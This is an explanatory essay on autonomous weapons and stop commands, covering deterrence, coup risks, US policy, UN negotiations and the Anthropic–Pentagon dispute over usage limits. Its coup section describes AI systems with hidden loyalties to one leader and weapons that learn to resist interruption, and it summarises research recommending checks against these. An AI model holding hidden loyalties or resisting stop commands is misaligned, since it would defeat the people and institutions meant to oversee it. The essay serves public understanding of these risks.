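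Greater losses from a clash don't always encourage restraint. If each country lost 10 points when two sets of hard-to-stop weapons clashed, with the other numbers as in the table, A should keep its weapons easy to stop when B's are hard to stop. Each country then wants to be the only one with hard-to-stop weapons, and gains by getting them first and making sure the other knows. Payne reports experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

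This is a better reason to build a weapon that nobody can stop than the fear of forged commands, because the enemy is supposed to know that the owners can't call it off. Another RAND paper describes Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour after an American first strike. It would need some autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult. If its owners launched it on a false alarm like the one Petrov caught, deterrence would have failed, and they might be unable to recall it during the two and a half days it would take to travel 6,000 kilometres.

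### Weapons that never refuse their commander

Rulers who want to use force against their own people need others to carry out the order. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. A refusal doesn't always prevent violence. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government found other commanders, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

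A weapon that obeys only its commander removes the check that soldiers provide by being able to refuse orders. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, each with a 1 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004 percent. If machines let 20 people do the same job, each with the same 1 percent chance of exposing it, that figure rises to about 82 percent. Soldiers influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a plot that needs fewer people is clearly safer for the plotters.

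Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument at length in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader instead of to the law, and about hidden loyalties that a developer could build into systems a government later puts in its weapons. They also warn that a few people might have sole access to the most capable AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. They recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, technical checks for hidden loyalties, and oversight that prevents any small group from controlling the most powerful systems alone.

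Coup plotters might not need an army of robots. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) argues that models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos will let a small group disrupt important digital infrastructure at the right moment. If a military uses autonomous weapons, that infrastructure could include the network that carries their stop commands.

An off switch protects the public from a coup only if somebody besides the plotter can use it. One proposal is to divide the authority, so that the commander needs approval from others to use weapons inside the country, while several independent people, such as a judge and an officer of the legislature, can order the weapons to stop. Suppose five people hold keys to the off switch. Each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing their key to a thief or misusing it, and a plotter has a 50 percent chance of capturing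 or intimidating each of them.

| Keys needed to stop the weapons | Chance per year of a wrongful stop | Chance that a plotter prevents a rightful stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 3% |
| Any two of five | 0.4% | 19% |
| Any three of five | less than 0.01% | 50% |

Requiring two keys greatly reduces the risk of a wrongful stop and still gives fairly good protection against a coup. Armed forces would object that even a small risk is unacceptable during an invasion, when a bribed judge could disarm the whole army. Coup plotters could also use a stop command to halt the weapons defending the government. Limiting each command to one city or unit would reduce both dangers. Outside the country, commanders could keep sole authority.

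Divided authority is also useless if the commander alone can replace the software, since an update could cancel the other keys. The people who hold those keys would have to approve updates too. The weapon also must not have learned to resist interruption. A designer who accepted the argument for an exception would help a plotter, because the weapon might treat a stop command from the legislature as if it came from an enemy.

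One reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that leaders may use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies, and that some may speed up the race with China. Leaders could use the same excuse to give their allies the keys. This would be harder if different institutions, including the opposition in the legislature, appointed the keyholders, but a leader who already controls the courts and the legislature would also control the keys held by their appointees.

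## What states and companies have decided

Governments have argued more about whether autonomous weapons need new rules than about who should control an off switch. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Must people be able to stop the weapon after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes, on states and their forces | No, though attackers must cancel an attack once it is clearly unlawful |
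| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, within the Defense Department, which can waive the review or rewrite the text | Only for operator-supervised weapons |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes, on federal agencies | AI must be "controllable", which needn't mean during the flight |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Yes, except where a commander judges that circumstances are exceptional | It expects people to monitor attacks that AI starts |
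| US-led political declaration on military AI (2023) | No | It gives deactivation as an example of a safeguard |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | No | No |
| Mandate from the UN weapons conference (November 2026) | It commits states to two more years of work | States haven't decided |

### The American directive and its overdue update

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, amended it slightly in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits, and that Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible office, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and didn't prohibit any particular weapon.

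The directive works mainly through a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It is reviewed again before the forces receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A weapon that nobody could recall might pass if the reviewers were confident it would stay within its limits of time and area.

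Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. A provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of waivers, so lawmakers should at least learn when the department skips the review. The directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has operated its own armed drones.

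President Trump ordered the update on 5 June 2026, with a deadline of 3 September. Three months after that deadline, no new text appears to be public. The order followed large operations in Venezuela and Iran in which the Pentagon used AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the 2023 text lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

The White House memorandum, NSPM-11, already requires all AI used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". That covers both stopping a drone in flight and correcting its software after it has hit the wrong building. The updated directive could resolve the ambiguity by specifying how soon people must be able to act.

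NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that neither adversaries nor suppliers can disable the AI that American forces depend on. Of these rules, this one comes closest to the argument for an exception, since it makes resistance to the enemy an official requirement. But the same paragraph also requires the AI to be controllable. The government therefore wants a machine that only its own side can stop, which is what signed commands are meant to provide.

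The memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. A framework accompanying Biden's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision about nuclear weapons. Congress separately endorsed human control over such decisions in a 2024 defence law, so the change doesn't by itself mean that machines are allowed to make them.

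### Machines that start attacks while people watch

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The revision added a chapter on the future, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished that June. The chapter describes current systems as having a human in the loop who "initiates actions", and future systems as having AI initiate them "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

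Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. But the official's statement isn't a rule, the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and the official didn't define "critical".

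When AI starts attacks and people monitor them, the people are "on the loop" and rely on a stop command arriving in time to halt a mistaken attack. The new doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has said he can imagine AI determining what to hit, according to the Associated Press report carried by WTOP. He added that people would first need confidence that the AI would deliver violence only where they intended.

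The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets this timetable:

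- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, consult Congress about the command's powers, including powers to buy equipment.
- By 7 January 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander.
- By 1 October 2027, begin initial operations.

A new combatant command needs legislation. The memo's signatories write that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate powers he already has. They describe the mission as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. One headquarters could also give every drone the same secure stop command more easily than several separate programmes could, but the published goals don't include this.

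The Pentagon office that helps teach the department's guidelines for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's report on the October audit. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. One protocol already requires scattered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves, so a rule on deactivation would fit the convention well.

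Members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. In 2019 they agreed on 11 nonbinding guiding principles. A 2023 report by their expert group, also nonbinding, recommended that states, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the time and area in which it operates.

In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text set out elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be binding, Anews reports in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

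The convention's review conference met from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations on rules to prevent machines from killing without human control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged states to support a mandate for a new protocol. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a treaty, but that Russia dragged out the proceedings and the United States also opposed binding rules. The Ukrainian outlet lists Ukraine, which is using these technologies in war, among the states that backed a protocol or were open to one.

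The conference agreed only to give the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, told reporters that states were "pushing the can down the road", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

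Nakamitsu has a point, because states that oppose a treaty have now agreed to help draft a text. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and the mandate does not oblige Russia or the United States to accept the experts' recommendations.

### Votes in New York

The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has approved a text on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

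| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the text did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Arranged informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Urged the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an instrument |

The full Assembly adopted the 2024 text by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, as Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Stop Killer Robots complains in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the 2025 text encouraged further exchanges but did not mandate more informal consultations like those held that May. In October 2026, 163 states, or 84 percent of the UN's members, approved a text that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

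These majorities are less useful than they look, because the resolutions aren't binding and often lack support from the states that matter most to an arms race. In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution, while China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye were among those abstaining, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

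Votes on related subjects follow a similar pattern. In late 2025 the Assembly adopted a text on military AI that did little more than arrange informal discussions. The vote was 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia both against. Another text, which demanded that people keep control over nuclear command systems, passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine. These governments declined to support the demand even though the text couldn't bind them, but their votes don't mean that they want machines to launch their missiles.

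### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour two levels of rules. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. In 2021 it recommended using the rest only against targets that are military by nature and only where civilians aren't present, with limits on how long, how widely and on what scale they operate. It also called for effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation".

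A ship's gun that fires at missiles could easily meet these conditions, because a sailor can turn it off. A loitering munition that searches for soldiers would be illegal no matter how good its off switch was. One that searches for tanks is harder to classify, because its operators can deactivate it only while they have a link. If the treaty required a working link throughout the attack, states that expect jamming would probably refuse to join. A more realistic rule might let the munition finish an attack on a tank that a person had selected, but require it to stop looking for new targets once it lost contact or a short time limit expired.

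The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* goes less far and isn't legally binding. The State Department presented it in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom but not Russia, China or India. It calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. This is nearly the same as the Pentagon's own "governable" principle, and neither covers weapons that are working as designed.

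In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it wanted to discuss: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A later Chinese paper used much the same list to describe unacceptable weapons. China thus treats the lack of an off switch as one feature of a weapon that states might ban.

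However, a weapon apparently must have all five characteristics to be banned. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a stop button, even if enemy jamming usually blocked it. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would cover few weapons that a government could lawfully use. China could support the ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

Russia says that existing law is sufficient and that discussion belongs in the Geneva expert group, where it has a veto. It objected to the 2023 resolution, arguing that the text would undermine that group. India has also preferred to keep talks in Geneva and has argued that a binding treaty is premature. Human Rights Watch (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations. The United Kingdom wants "context-appropriate human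 involvement" in attacks but has long argued that states can achieve this under existing law.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over whether a supplier may set limits that the law doesn't. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract that July. In September the department demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of its court petition in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

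Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that military decisions belong to the armed forces and describes the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Because the limit on weapons is based on how reliable the models are now, evidence that they had become more reliable could in principle remove the reason for it.

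Hegseth held that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. He and his officials also doubted that they could depend on a model whose maker might restrict it. A commander can't stop to negotiate with a supplier during an attack, and voters can't remove a company's executives.

On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label, traditionally associated with foreign adversaries, stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

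Courts have reached different results under the two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her.

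On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on a company's actions, not its motives. The ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon work but not work for the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat explains in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

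Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a brief on the other side. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no question broad enough to need all its judges (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

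The Pentagon is right to worry about a supplier that can secretly disable a weapon, but a restriction that both sides know about before they sign is much less dangerous. The department could have bought another company's model instead. It also had some reason to look at its contractors, because one of them might build Claude into a larger system that then refused a task. That risk is a better reason to require contractors to disclose and test such components than to impose a blanket exclusion.

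Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon disputed a commander's power to stop an attack or asked for a weapon that resists its own commanders. Anthropic's restriction resembles a weapon's ability to refuse an order to fire, and the Pentagon feared that a company could make a system stop.

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy three months after the designation. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is narrower. It applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, and agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that asked once for a restriction and then accepted a refusal wouldn't seem to be covered.

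### What other AI companies allow

Other laboratories have loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons and dropped that promise in February 2025. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each received a Pentagon contract with the same maximum value as Anthropic's.

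OpenAI reached its own agreement on classified work just as the Anthropic talks collapsed. Under the wording it published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not use them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That last condition makes the restriction very different from what Anthropic wanted, though the two sound similar. The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch, so the clause may permit a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch. If "policy" means the policy in force at the time, the Pentagon could also loosen the restriction by revising the directive.

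A company's terms are a poor substitute for public rules. They bind one supplier and one customer, they can change with the next contract, and they don't apply to an army that downloads a model published for anyone to run. They matter mostly while a few companies make much better models than everyone else.

### Whether a treaty would help

Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing rules are too general, not that autonomous weapons escape the law today. The rule against excessive civilian harm, for example, doesn't specify how long a munition may search or whether anyone must be able to recall it. A treaty could specify both before armies buy such weapons in large numbers. The UN human rights office also warns that autonomous weapons that target people will become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain unless states prohibit them. A ban would reduce the supply of factory-made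 weapons but would do less to stop someone from adding recognition software to a hobby drone.

Opponents reply that the same technology may make attacks more accurate, and that negotiators could write rules for today's machines just as those machines become obsolete. They also fear that careful states would obey while others cheated. Even if no state cheated, a treaty would tend to attract the states least likely to need restraining.

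The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines supports both sides. States negotiated it outside the Geneva convention because consensus there had produced weaker rules. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, yet production and trade fell sharply, and many armies outside the treaty used fewer mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to slow it. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure to leave if they feared an invasion.

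Treaties without inspections sometimes work. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has none, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has none either, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous arsenal after signing it. One likely reason for the difference is how much a country could expect to gain by cheating. Blinding lasers offered armies little that ordinary weapons didn't, whereas an autonomous drone that works under jamming offers a great deal.

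### Checking what a drone decided

Verification is the hardest problem because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be physically identical. An inspector who counted every drone in a warehouse would learn nothing about how their software selects targets, and a government could change that software after she left.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They would check evidence of human control after an attack instead of searching the software beforehand. Roughly, it would work like this:

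1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station stores the video she saw, her command and the time.
2. It computes a hash from this record. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one detail of the record.
3. The government sends the hash to an international body and keeps the record secret.
4. If another state later alleges that a machine made the decision, the government shows inspectors the record. They recompute the hash and compare it with the one they received.

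The inspectors learn nothing from the hash alone, so the government reveals no secrets unless someone challenges it. The government also can't forge a record after the accusation, because the new record wouldn't match the old hash.

A government could cheat by leaving some attacks out of its records. If 2 percent of its attacks have no record, inspectors who demand the records for 100 attacks chosen at random have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But they need their own list of attacks to choose from, and in a war they would have to compile it from wreckage, satellite pictures and the other side's claims. A record might also be missing only because a shell hit the control station.

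Matching records still wouldn't prove much about human control. They could show that somebody pressed a button before the attack, but not that the person had time to think or that the drone would have waited. A government could even program the control station to register a button press automatically. Records of stop commands would be more informative in one respect, because a government would struggle to explain why a drone attacked after receiving a genuine one.

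It is easier to demonstrate that a weapon has a working off switch than to show how a decision is made. Inspectors could pick a munition from a stockpile, watch its owners launch it at a test range, and ask them to call it off. The owners wouldn't have to reveal their codes or software. However, they could still disconnect the receivers when war broke out, and heavy jamming would give them a strong reason to.

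Physical limits are harder to reverse quickly. If a treaty allowed loitering munitions to search for no more than 30 minutes, manufacturers could give them batteries that last about that long, and inspectors could measure the batteries. Replacing thousands of batteries would take time and might attract attention. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour could then attack only within about 50 kilometres of its launch point and within about half an hour of launch. Inspecting the batteries would not show whether a person chose the target.
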